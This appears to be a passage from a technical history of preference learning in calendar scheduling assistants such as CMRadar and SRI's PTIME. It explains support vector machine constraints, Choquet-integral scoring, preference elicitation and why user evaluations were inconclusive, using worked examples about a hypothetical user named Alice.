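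Another option is to treat a refusal as uncertain evidence. Leffert (2006), in *Learning Others' Calendars*, an undergraduate thesis within the CMRadar project, did this for a different purpose: to estimate what was on colleagues' calendars from their replies to meeting requests. In one experiment, the simulated colleagues refused 10% of requests for a slot that was actually free. They refused 40% if they had a class then, 60% for a conference and 85% for a seminar. If the program initially considers all four possibilities equally likely, one refusal lowers the probability that the slot is free from 25% to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.40 + 0.60 + 0.85), or about 5%. Later acceptances can raise it again.

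The same reasoning would work for preferences. Suppose a user refuses 60% of requests for free slots they dislike and, for unrelated reasons, 10% of requests for free slots they like. Each refusal then multiplies the odds that they dislike the slot by six. If they instead refuse 30% of requests for slots they like, each refusal only doubles the odds. The weight w₃ in Oh and Smith's formula could make all refusals count for less, but someone would have to choose it without knowing how often this user has other reasons to refuse. Alice's physiotherapy would mislead even the probabilistic version, which would treat five refusals with one cause as five independent pieces of evidence.

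Whether people accept a slot also seems to depend on whether participants can see each other's answers. In *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls*, Zou, Meir and Parkes (2015) analyzed more than 340,000 polls from Doodle, a website where people mark the times they could attend an event. Participants marked an average of 53% of the slots as available when they could see earlier answers, compared with 39% when they could not. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the number of slots and participants. The people who created the polls chose whether answers would be visible, so the two groups of polls may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the availability people report is partly a response to others in the group.

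The additional approvals went to the most popular slots and, surprisingly, to the least popular ones. Zou and colleagues explained the approvals of unpopular slots as an attempt to look cooperative. Approving a slot that nobody else wants carries little risk, because the group is unlikely to choose it. CMRadar's learner was partly protected from being misled by such approvals because it counted confirmed times instead of acceptances. But it counted refusals in full, whether or not the user had felt social pressure to accept.

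Some scheduling tools deliberately conceal the reason for a refusal. *groupTime* (Brzozowski, Carattini and colleagues, 2006) asked people to express their availability as preferences, partly to preserve "plausible deniability", so that colleagues could not be sure whether someone was busy or merely unwilling. Users might tell their own assistant what they would not tell a colleague, but a passive learner cannot ask them, unlike the active learner that PTIME's designers planned.

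### Which meeting to move

When a calendar is nearly full, a new meeting often fits only if an old one moves. Oh and Smith called this "bumping". A time-of-day score is not enough to decide which meeting to bump, because that also depends on who will attend and what the meeting is for. Their second learner compares two meetings and predicts which one the user would rather move.

The program used only the features in CMRadar's standard meeting record, which has fields for the initiator, duration, location, time, priority, attendees and purpose. It first turned each feature into a score, the same way it scored times of day. A classifier, which is a program that sorts cases into categories, then combined the scores to choose between "bump" and "don't bump". Unlike a weighted sum, this design does not fix in advance how the scores combine.

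The program derives its training examples from which meetings the user moves and which she leaves in place. Suppose Alice has five meetings and moves one of them to make room for a sixth. The program infers that she values each of the four she could have moved instead at least as much as the one she moved, and that she values the new meeting more than the one she moved. Her one decision yields five pairwise preferences. The program also adds each pair in reverse, because the classifier does not automatically treat "A ranks above B" as equivalent to "B ranks below A." If Alice leaves her calendar alone and the new meeting is not scheduled, the program ranks the new meeting below the other five.

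PTIME also learned from pairs, but it showed its users the options. CMRadar's learner generated the alternatives after the decision, so they could include meetings that Alice never considered moving.

Oh and Smith tested this learner on a synthetic user that always bumped the least important meeting, with importance measured by a weighted sum of the meeting's features. They varied the number of features from 1 to 10 when the values were continuous, and up to 30 when each feature was either present or absent. They compared five kinds of classifier with random guessing on 35 test decisions.

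With five continuous features, the classifiers' accuracy began to level off after about 10 bumping decisions. The two best were a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two categories, and a statistical method called joint Bayes. Both misjudged fewer than 10% of the pairs. Decision trees, the method behind CAP, misjudged about 20%. With up to 10 features, the two best classifiers chose exactly the meeting the user would have bumped in more than 90% of cases. The figure rose above 95% when the researchers also counted choices that were nearly as good according to the true formula.

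The synthetic user probably favored some methods over others. When importance is a weighted sum, the boundary between "bump" and "don't bump" is a flat surface that cuts across all the features. A support vector machine can find such a boundary easily, while a decision tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate it in steps. The methods might have ranked differently for a user who never moves a meeting with the boss and otherwise moves the shortest one, a rule that a tree represents well. The test also covered only 35 decisions, so 90% means about 32 correct, and each additional mistake lowers the figure by nearly three points.

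More importantly, the experiment gave the classifier the correct score for every feature. In actual use, the program would first have to learn from behavior how much each attendee or type of meeting matters to the user, and errors in those scores would carry over to the classifier. Oh and Smith tested the two levels of their design separately and presented both experiments as proofs of principle.

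Ten to fifteen bumping decisions take time to collect, because people bump meetings less often than they schedule them. Mitchell's calendar gained about 70 meetings a month. If one in ten of those had required moving another meeting, the learner would have needed about six to nine weeks to collect 10 to 15 examples, a large part of the four months that preferences stayed stable.

People also bump meetings for reasons other than importance. Crawford and Veloso argued that agents should learn which meetings are easy to reschedule, given their size and who attends. In their simulation, making room for a 20-person meeting usually displaced small meetings, which the agents could quickly move. Alice might likewise move a conversation with her closest collaborator and keep a departmental meeting that matters less to her, because she can reschedule the conversation with one message. A classifier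 could learn to predict this choice from the number and identity of the attendees. But Oh and Smith's interpretation, that the bumped meeting is the least important, would be wrong. If an assistant relied on it to decide which meeting Alice should skip when she is ill, it would wrongly choose the conversation with her collaborator.

*PEARL* (2026) introduced a test that gives language models a similar task. Each model has to resolve a series of calendar conflicts over a year and infer the user's preferences as it goes. One model, Qwen-3-30B-Think, had an average error rate of 35%.

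## PTIME's first preference learner, in simulation and in office use, 2004–2006

SRI's assistant displayed the scheduling options itself, so it had a record of every schedule a user had seen and the one they picked. CMRadar's learner had to reconstruct the rejected options from the negotiations it observed. SRI's work began with PCalM, a calendar agent built before PTIME. Berry and colleagues described PCalM as an early test of the idea that an assistant must adapt to its user's changing needs to stay useful. In PTIME, a component called PLIANT learned the user's preferences.

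PLIANT learned preferences about time for under-constrained requests. It scored each candidate schedule with a weighted sum of features and learned by adjusting the weights. The features listed by Berry, Gervasio and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant* included the day of the week, the start time and fragmentation (the degree to which meetings break up a person's free time).

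### From one choice to a set of weights

When a user picked one of 15 displayed candidate schedules, PLIANT gained 14 pairwise preferences, one for each schedule the user had passed over. According to Oh and Smith, it added these preferences as constraints to the quadratic optimization at the core of a support vector machine. Each constraint required the chosen schedule to score higher than a rejected one.

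As an invented example, suppose Alice makes two requests for a one-hour meeting and the program uses only two features, z₁ and z₂. z₁ is 1 for a morning meeting and 0 for an afternoon one. z₂ is 1 if the meeting leaves her remaining free time that day in one block and 0 if it splits that time.

| Request | Candidate schedule | Morning (z₁) | Free time in one block (z₂) | Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
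| First | Tuesday 16:00 | 0 | 1 | Picked |
| First | Tuesday 10:00 | 1 | 0 | |
| First | Tuesday 14:00 | 0 | 0 | |
| Second | Thursday 10:00 | 1 | 0 | Picked |
| Second | Thursday 14:00 | 0 | 0 | |

The score is a₁z₁ + a₂z₂. A support vector machine requires the chosen schedule to outscore the alternatives by at least 1, a margin set by convention. Many pairs of weights will usually satisfy this, and the machine selects the pair with the lowest a₁² + a₂².

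Alice's first choice gives two constraints. Tuesday at 16:00 must beat 10:00, so a₂ − a₁ ≥ 1, and it must beat 14:00, so a₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1. At this point, unbroken free time raises a slot's score, and being in the morning has no effect on it.

Her second choice adds a₁ ≥ 1. Combined with the first constraint, this requires a₂ ≥ 2, and the weights become a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2. The program now models Alice as liking mornings but caring twice as much about keeping her free time together. It can also rank kinds of schedules it has never shown her. For example, a morning meeting that leaves her free time in one block scores 3, higher than every candidate in the table.

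Suppose that on a third request Alice picks Friday at 10:00, which splits her free time, over Friday at 16:00, which doesn't. This requires a₁ − a₂ ≥ 1, the reverse of what her first choice required, and no weights can satisfy both. The standard form of the method allows violations of these constraints, with a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. If the penalty is high and equal for all pairs, both weights settle at 1, so after one inconsistent choice the method no longer ranks either of her two preferences above the other.

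Alice may have had a reason that the two features leave out, such as a train to catch on Friday afternoon. Or she may have changed her mind for good, in which case her first choice is the misleading one. The optimization treats both cases alike. In 2005, Berry and colleagues were still planning a learner that would respond to sharp changes in preferences and also recognize the stable periods between them.

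Clicking on one of 15 schedules ranks it above the other 14, which settles 14 of the 105 possible pairs. The other 91 remain undecided because the choice doesn't rank the rejected schedules against each other. Picking one item from 15 conveys at most log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits of information, roughly as much as four yes-or-no answers. A complete ranking would convey up to about 40 bits. The choice conveys less when the program could already have predicted it.

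### What the first model left out

The weighted sum was easy to learn, and the component of PTIME that searched for good schedules could use the same formula that ranked them. Berry and colleagues wrote in 2007 that finding preferred schedules under this model had been straightforward and that refining the model with support vector machines had been effective.

They also noted that the model had features only for time, so it could not represent a preference about who attends, and that it could not represent how time and other criteria affect each other.

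The sample dialogue with Helen shows the first limit. Two of her options are at 10 on Monday, one without Bob and the other with her report deadline at risk. Both have the same day, start time and effect on her free time, so choosing one over the other doesn't change the weights. In 2005 the designers were adding features for whether an option met each part of the request, so that PTIME could start to learn which compromises a person would accept.

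A plain sum of scores has trouble even with preferences about time alone. Suppose a user prefers mornings on Monday and afternoons on Friday. If the model adds one score for the day and another for the part of the day, the difference in score between morning and afternoon is the same every day, so the model can't fit both preferences. A separate feature for each combination of day and hour would solve this, but the model would have to learn many more weights from the same few choices.

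### Which schedules to display

PTIME could usually find more schedules than it could show, so it had to choose which ones to list, and it could use that choice to learn actively. An active learning program usually picks examples only for how much it can learn from them, but PTIME's user was waiting for a meeting time and had little use for informative but inconvenient options. Berry and colleagues wanted each list to include the most desirable schedule, offer choices that differ in kind, and help the program learn.

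These aims conflict most when the program is new. The schedules with the highest current scores serve the user well only if those scores are roughly right. Showing varied schedules might correct the scores sooner, but it fills part of the list with schedules the program predicts the user will dislike.

In 2005, PLIANT's designers used synthetic users to study this conflict and compare several strategies for selecting the candidates. PLIANT learned these users' preferences under a range of conditions, but the choice of strategy involved tradeoffs.

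A less varied list can teach the program more, as Alice's example shows. After her first choice, the weights were 0 for mornings and 1 for unbroken free time. The program would therefore give its top score to both a morning and an afternoon meeting if each left her free time in one block. Her choice between those two would show whether she likes mornings. A more varied pair, such as a morning meeting that keeps her free time together and an afternoon meeting that splits it, would teach the program less, because it could already predict her choice from her preference for unbroken time. Schedules near the top of the list often have nearly equal scores, so the program can't predict which one the user will choose.

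A synthetic user with fixed preferences can always tell two nearly equal schedules apart, but a person may accept the first one that is good enough. The comparisons from which a program learns most about a synthetic user may therefore be the ones where human choices are least reliable.

Showing only the options currently ranked highest can also leave mistakes uncorrected. If an untypical early choice gives mornings a high weight, the next lists may contain only morning times. Alice's choices among 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00 will then never produce a pair that compares a morning with an afternoon.

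A method published in 2007 replaced the fixed strategy with a decision made afresh for each request, based on the entropy of the available schedules. Entropy measures how evenly a set of items is spread over different categories:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of items in category k. Taking only the day of the week as an illustration, candidates spread evenly over five days have an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If 14 out of 15 are on Tuesday and one is on Wednesday, it is 0.35 bits.

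PTIME adopted an entropy-based method to find a list of schedules that were both desirable and diverse. When entropy was high, the method selected schedules that differed strongly from one another, to learn the user's broad preferences. When entropy was low, the available schedules were much alike, so the method used a strategy suited to learning finer distinctions. In experiments, this method balanced learning efficiency and user satisfaction better than any fixed strategy in the comparison.

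### Learning from corrections in a simulated calendar

Weber and Pollack (2005), in *Simulating Users to Support the Design of Activity Management Systems*, studied a way for users to give feedback other than choosing from a list. They used a synthetic user for PTIME and a simpler learner than PLIANT. Their program accepted or rejected meeting requests with fixed times, without showing any alternatives, and the synthetic user gave feedback on those decisions at the end of each day.

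Each synthetic user had three kinds of preferences, all on a scale from 1 to 4:

- how reluctant the user was to meet in each of 25 blocks of the working week, five per day;
- how closely together the user wanted meetings to be;
- how much preparation time the user needed between a request and the meeting.

A request had to be important enough for its time block, avoid leaving too many meetings isolated, and arrive early enough. The program started with a random profile of the user. After each day, it kept the better of the current profile and the best one so far, then altered that profile and tried the new version the next day.

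The researchers compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the program received only the number of correct decisions. In the other, it learned which decisions were wrong. It could get this information by observing the user restore rejected meetings to the calendar and delete unwanted ones. They tested both on 20 synthetic users, each with 20 requests a day, until the program had found the user's exact profile.

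Specific corrections worked better throughout. With them, the program needed about 500 days to find the exact preferences, but fewer than 30 to bring its errors down to 25% or less. With only a daily score, average errors did not reach zero until nearly day 3,000.

Weber and Pollack thought that 30 days was approaching a practical learning time. But at 20 requests a day, 30 days means 600 decisions. At the rate of Mitchell's calendar, they would take more than eight months, twice as long as the preferences of CAP's users had stayed stable. Even then, one decision in four could be wrong, or five a day for the synthetic user.

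The program used only one of the two kinds of correction. When it rejected a request, it recorded which of the three tests had failed. If the user restored that meeting, those tests had been too strict, and the program could relax each of them. If the user deleted a meeting that the program had accepted, at least one test had been too lenient, but the program could not determine which. It did not use these deletions and changed the corresponding values at random.

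Treating preferences as requirements made restored meetings easy to interpret, but it also removed much of the difficulty of scheduling. A meeting's importance could not make up for short notice, whereas a real user would surely meet the director without two hours to prepare. Weber and Pollack planned to replace the three requirements with a weighted sum. They also pointed out that tests with a synthetic user can't show which form of feedback a real person would prefer.

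### Fifteen users for a week

PTIME's developers soon had evidence from office use. In 2005 an external agency was testing whether PTIME could learn its users' preferences. *Deploying a Personalized Time Management Agent* (Berry, Conley and colleagues, 2006) describes putting the system into use. In CALO's second-year test, fifteen people used it for a week. Some of them were its own developers, who knew how the learning worked and had reason to be patient with it.

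A week is short for this purpose. Someone with as many meetings as Mitchell would schedule about 16 a week. If all of them went through PTIME and each list had 15 candidates, the learner would gain 224 pairwise preferences, but from only 16 decisions. Yorke-Smith (2018) later reported in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* that PTIME's developers thought CALO's evaluations had paid too little attention to whether the technology was useful and usable.

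The lists turned out to be a problem because the candidates often differed by only half an hour. If a one-hour meeting can start on any hour or half hour and must fit between 9:00 and 17:00, an empty day offers 15 possible start times, so one free Tuesday can fill the entire list. Ranking by score encourages such lists. Moving a good schedule by half an hour barely changes its features, so the second-ranked schedule is often the top one shifted slightly.

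A list like this gives the user little real choice and the learner little information. Suppose that Alice picks 10:00 from a list of all 15 start times on Tuesday. Two of the 14 pairs suggest that she prefers later times, because she passed over 9:00 and 9:30, and the other 12 suggest that she prefers earlier ones. None compares Tuesday with any other day. If she would have been equally happy with 10:30, at least one of the 14 records a preference she doesn't have.

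Early lists could also contain no good option, because a new learner has no reliable scores for finding one. Choosing at random could fail too. If the week has 75 possible start times, 15 on each of five empty days, and Alice would be happy with 5 of them, a random list of 15 would include none of those 5 times about 32% of the time.

PTIME's designers found in informal studies that people had little tolerance for bad suggestions. Bad suggestions are most likely in the first days of use, so users might give up before the learner had gathered enough of their choices to improve. The designers later added a setup phase in which users could state some of their preferences.

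### Feedback lost when users bypassed the system

A user who disliked every option on the list could instead enter the meeting by hand in the ordinary calendar. PLIANT received no record of these rejections, because it learned only from selections that users made within PTIME.

The missing cases would have been especially informative. If Alice turns down all 15 candidates and books Wednesday at 13:00 herself, she gives the system 15 pairwise preferences, one more than an ordinary selection gives, because she has shown that she prefers her time to each candidate. Since the model failed completely on this request, these preferences are the support vector machine constraints that its current weights are most likely to violate, so they would change the weights most.

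Losing the bookings that users make by hand also biases the remaining evidence. Suppose PTIME starts with a wrong preference for mornings and Alice makes ten requests. For eight of them the time matters to her, and she books afternoons by hand. For the other two any time will do, and she takes a morning from PTIME's list. The learner receives the two morning choices but none of the afternoon bookings that contradict its initial preference. Judging by its record, Alice would seem to have accepted a suggestion every time, although she ignored the suggestions for eight of the ten requests.

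The experiments with synthetic users did not reveal this problem. A synthetic user responds to the list it receives and has no other calendar to use, so even a bad list produces a training example. With real users, bad lists could leave the learner with fewer examples when it most needed them.

One possible remedy is to use corrections in the calendar as feedback, as Weber and Pollack did with their synthetic user. PTIME's designers were investigating a similar idea for a different learner, which was to decide when the system should act without asking. They wanted to know whether it could infer that a scheduling decision had been wrong when the user undid it. For PLIANT, the program would have had to match a manual entry to the request that the user had abandoned, perhaps by comparing participants and titles.

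However, such a match would not always be evidence of which times Alice preferred. She might have left PTIME because it was slow, or because Bob stopped by and suggested Wednesday at 13:00. As with the refusals that CMRadar counted, an observer would not know the reason for her action.

The other remedy is to let users reject a list within the system. In the sample dialogue, after seeing the first four options, Helen tells PTIME that she doesn't mind overlapping meetings and wants more options of that kind. PTIME offers two more, and she takes Tuesday at 9:30, although Bob may have to leave early. Her comment shows what she would accept, which a manual calendar entry could not. By 2007, PTIME's users could reject all the displayed schedules and revise the request. If the revision did not change what the user was asking for, a learner that kept the rejected list could compare each schedule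 on it with the one the user finally chose.

The test with real users also showed that the synthetic users' preferences had lacked trade-offs between criteria. Those preferences covered only days and hours, so PLIANT's success with synthetic users could not show that it would handle people who weigh a convenient time against a colleague's absence. SRI later replaced the weighted sum with its multi-criteria model.

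### Meetings whose time the user did not choose

The times of some meetings in the test did not reflect the user's own preferences. A seminar has a fixed time, and a visitor's interviews depend on when the visitor is in the building and when each interviewer is free. A user who might never agree to five consecutive meetings for themselves would readily schedule them for a guest who is there for a single day.

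Meetings of this kind can mislead a learner that treats every selection as a preference. Suppose Alice uses PTIME to enter a weekly seminar held on Thursday at 16:00. If the request includes the fixed time, only one schedule qualifies, so there are no pairs to learn from and the weights don't change. But if PTIME treats the request as open and displays 15 candidates, Alice must look for Thursday at 16:00 among them. Selecting it creates 14 pairs favoring a late hour that someone else set. If the right time isn't on the list, she will enter the seminar by hand.

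Seminars did not cause this problem for the Calendar Apprentice, because it predicted what would go on the calendar, and a seminar that always meets at the same time is among the easiest events to predict. PLIANT used its records to infer what a person wanted, so it could treat the seminar's fixed time as evidence of a strong preference. Five weeks of the Thursday seminar would produce up to 70 pairs in favor of 16:00, which could outweigh the choices Alice made freely.

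The interviews pose a harder problem than the seminar because Alice does choose among several possible times. She chooses for the visitor, perhaps to leave a gap for lunch or to put the most senior interviewer first. A learner could separate these choices from her own preferences if she marked the meetings as arranged for someone else, but that would take an extra step each time and wouldn't help her schedule the meeting at hand.

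## PTIME's second preference model and why its learning could not be confirmed, 2006–2007

PLIANT could learn that Alice liked mornings, but not whether she would rather shorten a meeting or hold it without Bob. To learn such compromises, PTIME needed a model that covered more than time. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2006), in *Multi-Criteria Evaluation in User-Centric Distributed Scheduling Agents*, proposed that each person's agent should learn a function of several criteria, with other people's interests as just one of them. By 2007 PTIME had such a function. It scored each candidate schedule on seven criteria:

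- how well the meeting fits the requested time window;
- its duration;
- overlaps and other conflicts with existing meetings;
- its location;
- who can attend;
- changes to the time or length of existing meetings;
- the preferences of the other people affected.

The designers took these criteria from their interviews at SRI and from earlier research. They chose concepts that users already knew, so that people could state preferences about them and understand the program's explanations. They left out a schedule's stability and its overall disturbance to the calendar, although interviewees had mentioned both. Both depend on the entire schedule, and including them would have made the search for good candidates too difficult.

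### Criteria that interact

Suppose Alice asks for an hour with a client on Wednesday afternoon, and no such slot is free. PTIME finds a full hour on Friday, ten minutes on Wednesday afternoon, and 35 minutes late on Wednesday morning. Alice would take the last option because it is tolerable in both length and time, while each of the others fails completely on one. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 1 on these two criteria, and the totals under two weighted sums and under PTIME's new formula.

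| Candidate schedule | Length | Time | Equal weights | Length 0.8, time 0.2 | New formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hour, Friday | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Ten minutes, Wednesday afternoon | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 35 minutes, late Wednesday morning | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

No weighted sum with non-negative weights that add up to 1 can rank the compromise first. If length has weight w, the Friday meeting scores w and the ten-minute meeting scores 1 − w. At least one of these scores is 0.5 or more, while the compromise always scores 0.45. More training examples would therefore not help.

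The new formula was the second-order Choquet integral, a simplified version of a formula that the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1953. It has a weight for each criterion, as before, and also a weight for each pair of criteria. The program multiplies the pair's weight by the lower of the two scores:

F = sum of aᵢ × zᵢ over all criteria + sum of aᵢⱼ × min(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs

The last column of the table uses weights of 0.2 for length, 0.2 for time and 0.6 for the pair. The compromise scores 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.45. The Friday meeting scores only 0.2, all from its length, because the lower of its two scores is 0. The ten-minute meeting also scores 0.2.

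A positive pair weight makes two criteria complementary, so a schedule has to do reasonably well on both to score highly. A negative pair weight makes them substitutes. For example, with single weights of 0.7 and a pair weight of −0.4, the Friday meeting would score 0.7, and a meeting of the right length at the right time would score only 0.3 more. If all the pair weights are zero, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum.

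A simpler solution in Alice's case is to score the compromise at 0.6 on each criterion instead of 0.45, so that a weighted sum with equal weights ranks it first. But rescaling the criteria does not always work. *About the Choquet integral as an aggregator in the framework of MCDA* (Marichal and Roubens, 1999) describes someone comparing four cars. Of two cheap cars, this person prefers the one that uses less fuel to the more comfortable one. Of two expensive cars with the same differences in fuel use and comfort, they prefer the more comfortable one. The price cancels out of each comparison, so a weighted sum cannot fit both choices, just as it cannot fit a preference for mornings on Monday and afternoons on Friday.

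Similarly, a calendar user might prefer a full-length meeting, even at another time, if everyone can attend, but a short meeting at the requested time if half the group is missing. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for attendance, 0.1 for length, 0.2 for time, and 0.4 for attendance and length as a pair. With everyone present, the long meeting scores 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8 and the short one 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If attendance scores 0 when half the group is missing, the order reverses, with 0.1 for the long meeting and 0.2 for the short one.

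PTIME's model had 28 coefficients, one for each of its seven criteria and one for each of the 21 pairs. The full Choquet integral, which can also represent interactions among three or more criteria, would have had 128. Berry and colleagues chose the smaller version because it was easier to specify and explain, and because PTIME had to evaluate the formula at every step of its search for schedules.

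Even 28 coefficients are worth having only if they often change which schedule ranks first. Lust calculated in *Choquet integral versus weighted sum in multicriteria decision contexts* how often a Choquet integral with random coefficients selects an option that no weighted sum could. With two criteria, the probability is at most 25%. For Alice's three options it is about 20%, since the compromise wins whenever both single weights are below 0.45, and 0.45² is 0.20. The maximum is 44% with three criteria and approaches 100% as more are added, but only particular sets of options come close to these maximums. The calculation treats all coefficients as equally likely, and real users' criteria may interact less than random coefficients imply.

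### From stated preferences to starting weights

The first weights came from a setup phase that SRI added to PTIME. It was a series of screens, and the user could skip any of them. On one screen, the user could sort the criteria into four groups. PTIME used the groups to infer how important each criterion was, and the criteria's relative positions to infer how pairs of them interacted.

Another way to elicit preferences is to ask people to rank sample schedules, as groupTime did. PTIME's designers thought that sample schedules would take users more effort to understand, especially for over-constrained requests. To judge whether to drop Bob from an imaginary meeting, Alice would have to know what the meeting was for and what else was on everyone's calendars. She would already know these things when she saw real examples while using PTIME. The designers also wanted people to be able to start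 after a short setup.

PTIME used Marichal and Roubens's method to turn the answers into weights. The method expresses each statement as an inequality with a margin, ε, and finds the weights that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest possible ε. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software can solve. The method defines a criterion's overall importance as its own weight plus half the weight of every pair it belongs to. In the first example above, length and time each have an importance of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

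Suppose there are only two criteria, and Alice's answers imply that length matters more than time and that the two are complementary. The program must then satisfy these conditions:

- importance of length − importance of time ≥ ε;
- pair weight ≥ ε;
- the three weights add up to 1;
- neither single weight is negative.

Half the pair's weight counts toward each criterion's importance, so the pair's weight cancels out of the first condition. The largest possible ε is 0.5, with weights of 0.5 for length, 0 for time and 0.5 for the pair. These weights give length an importance of 0.75 and time an importance of 0.25.

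Alice gave PTIME only a ranking, and the rule of maximizing the margin made length three times as important as time. Weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 would also fit her statements, but with a smaller margin. As Marichal and Roubens point out, the less information the user gives, the more solutions are possible. With only a few screens of answers, the method itself could therefore determine many of PTIME's 28 coefficients.

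Users' statements can also contradict one another. Suppose Alice's answers on several screens imply that length matters more than time, time more than attendance, and attendance more than length. Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≥ 3ε, so the margin ε cannot be positive. PTIME relaxed or removed such statements until the rest were consistent. It did this without consulting the user, because its designers thought the extra confusion would outweigh any benefit. Yet which statement it removes can make a large difference. Length becomes Alice's most important criterion if the third statement is removed, but her least important if the first is.

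If a user skipped all the screens, PTIME gave each criterion a weight of 1/7 and each pair a weight of zero.

PTIME also let users state preferences with each request. They could type phrases such as "tues afternoon" or "prefer 3pm", mark a participant as optional, and correct the interpretation that PTIME showed them. Users liked this better than filling in a form. Typed phrases did not suit very detailed preferences, such as a time between 10 and 11 or soon after noon but not between 11 and 11:30. Berry and colleagues had found that people rarely made such requests, and thought it better for users to leave these details out and apply them when choosing from the list. This made requests quicker to enter, but some choices would then depend on preferences that PTIME had no record of.

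### Learning from choices

For each candidate, the program calculates the seven scores and, for each of the 21 pairs of scores, the lower of the two. The new formula is still a weighted sum, now of these 28 numbers, so PTIME could keep PLIANT's support vector machine, with the added requirements that the weights on single scores stay between 0 and 1 and the weights on pairs between −1 and 1.

Suppose Alice picks the compromise over the Friday meeting and the ten-minute one. If the three weights add up to 1, the compromise scores 0.45, so each single weight must be below 0.45 and the pair weight above 0.1. From this one choice, the learner can infer that length and time are complementary for her, which the old model could not represent. But single weights of 0.4 with a pair weight of 0.2 fit her choice just as well as single weights of 0.2 with a pair weight of 0.6. The learner also can't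 learn anything from her choice about criteria on which the three options don't differ, such as location.

To combine the elicited and learned weights, PTIME used this formula:

F′(Z) = α × A·Z + (1 − α) × W·Z

Z is the list of 28 numbers for a candidate. A·Z is the candidate's score under the elicited weights, A, and W·Z is its score under the learned weights, W. The factor α determines how much the elicited weights count, and it decreases as the person uses the system.

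For example, suppose there are two criteria and Alice skipped the setup screens, so her starting weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The learned weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

| α | Combined weights (length, time, pair) | Full hour, Friday | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

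The compromise ranks first once α falls below 0.83. Lowering α gradually protects a new user from weights based on two or three choices. But how fast α should fall depends on how informative the choices are as well as how many there are. After twenty requests that PTIME could easily satisfy in full, the learner would still have little evidence about which compromises Alice prefers. If α had fallen on schedule anyway, PTIME would be replacing her stated preferences with weights based on almost no evidence.

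### The results in 2007

In artificial experiments, where feedback was consistent with a known preference model, the learned weights converged to that model. This showed that the learning method worked when its assumptions held. Earlier experiments with synthetic users had shown the same for PLIANT.

The results with people were much less clear. Berry and colleagues found only a weak correlation between users' elicited preferences and their "true" ones. They could not show that an elicited model was better than one with random weights, or that learning converged to a real user's preferences. Users were still satisfied with PTIME. It offered them reasonable options from the start, and they came to trust it more over time. The paper does not give the size of the correlation or the number of participants, and refers to an SRI technical note from February 2007 for the details.

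The researchers themselves put "true" in quotation marks. One reason they gave for their inconclusive results was the difficulty of uncovering people's true preferences or approximating them with a metric. An unreliable benchmark lowers the measured correlation even if the elicited preferences are good. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. If both the elicited preferences and the benchmark had a reliability of 0.5, a real correlation of 0.8 would be measured as 0.4.

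Another result seems contradictory at first. The learned model reproduced the full ranking of schedules inexactly, yet it became good at suggesting the schedules that users liked most. The researchers measured the ranking by Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings of the same n items:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings, and ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a model ranks a user's favorite of five schedules first but puts the other four in reverse order. The differences are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3, their squares add up to 20, and ρ is 0. A second model that swaps the top two schedules and ranks the rest correctly has a ρ of 0.9, although its first suggestion is wrong. The first model is more useful for a scheduling assistant, so a low ρ does not necessarily mean the model has failed.

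### Why the results were inconclusive

Berry and colleagues attributed the inconclusive results partly to how few people took part in CALO's evaluations and how few choices they made. With few participants, even a substantial benefit can go undetected. Suppose elicited weights work better than random ones for 70% of people, and a test has ten participants. The result would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the elicited weights worked better for at least nine of the ten, which would happen in about 15% of such tests.

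The shortage of choices is a good explanation for the lack of evidence of convergence, since a few selections provide far too little information to learn 28 coefficients. It explains less about the comparison between elicited and random weights, because an elicited model is complete before the user makes any choices. More choices would have allowed more comparisons between the two models, but would not have improved the elicited one. To get more data, SRI built a system for testing different models and learning methods.

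#### An acceptable option near the top

In the experiments, one of the first three schedules on the list was usually acceptable. This left little room for learning to improve the results, and it may explain why random weights did so well. If PTIME listed ten schedules in random order and five were acceptable, at least one of the first three would be acceptable 92% of the time. With three acceptable schedules the figure would be 71%, and with one it would be 30%.

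Random weights should rank schedules better than random order would. In a proper Choquet model, a higher score on one criterion never lowers the total, and the coefficients add up to 1. A schedule that satisfies all seven criteria therefore scores 1 whatever the weights are, and no other schedule can score higher. If such a schedule exists, elicited, learned and random weights can all put it first. Random weights were a harder baseline to beat than the random time preferences in Oh and Smith's simulation because the model already contained the assumption that people want what they asked for.

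If this explanation is right, the models should differ more on over-constrained requests, where no schedule satisfies everything and the weights determine which compromise ranks first. Berry and colleagues also cited the difference between "interesting" and "uninteresting" requests as a reason their results were unclear. An average over both kinds could hide a real benefit on the difficult ones. They were considering a separate, simpler model that would be easier to elicit and learn for under-constrained requests, and would keep the 28 coefficients for requests that required compromises.

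The quality of the lists also depended on PTIME's schedule search. If the search found several good schedules, users could be satisfied even when the preference model ranked them badly. Yorke-Smith, looking back on PTIME's evaluations, warned that judging one component by a test of the whole system can be misleading.

#### Taking the first acceptable option

The researchers suspected that users were satisficing, partly because Leysia Palen's 1999 study of calendar use at Sun Microsystems had found that scheduling was often more about satisficing than optimizing. Berry and colleagues had cited Palen's study in their 2006 position paper, before they had the results, and argued there that satisfaction mattered more than optimality.

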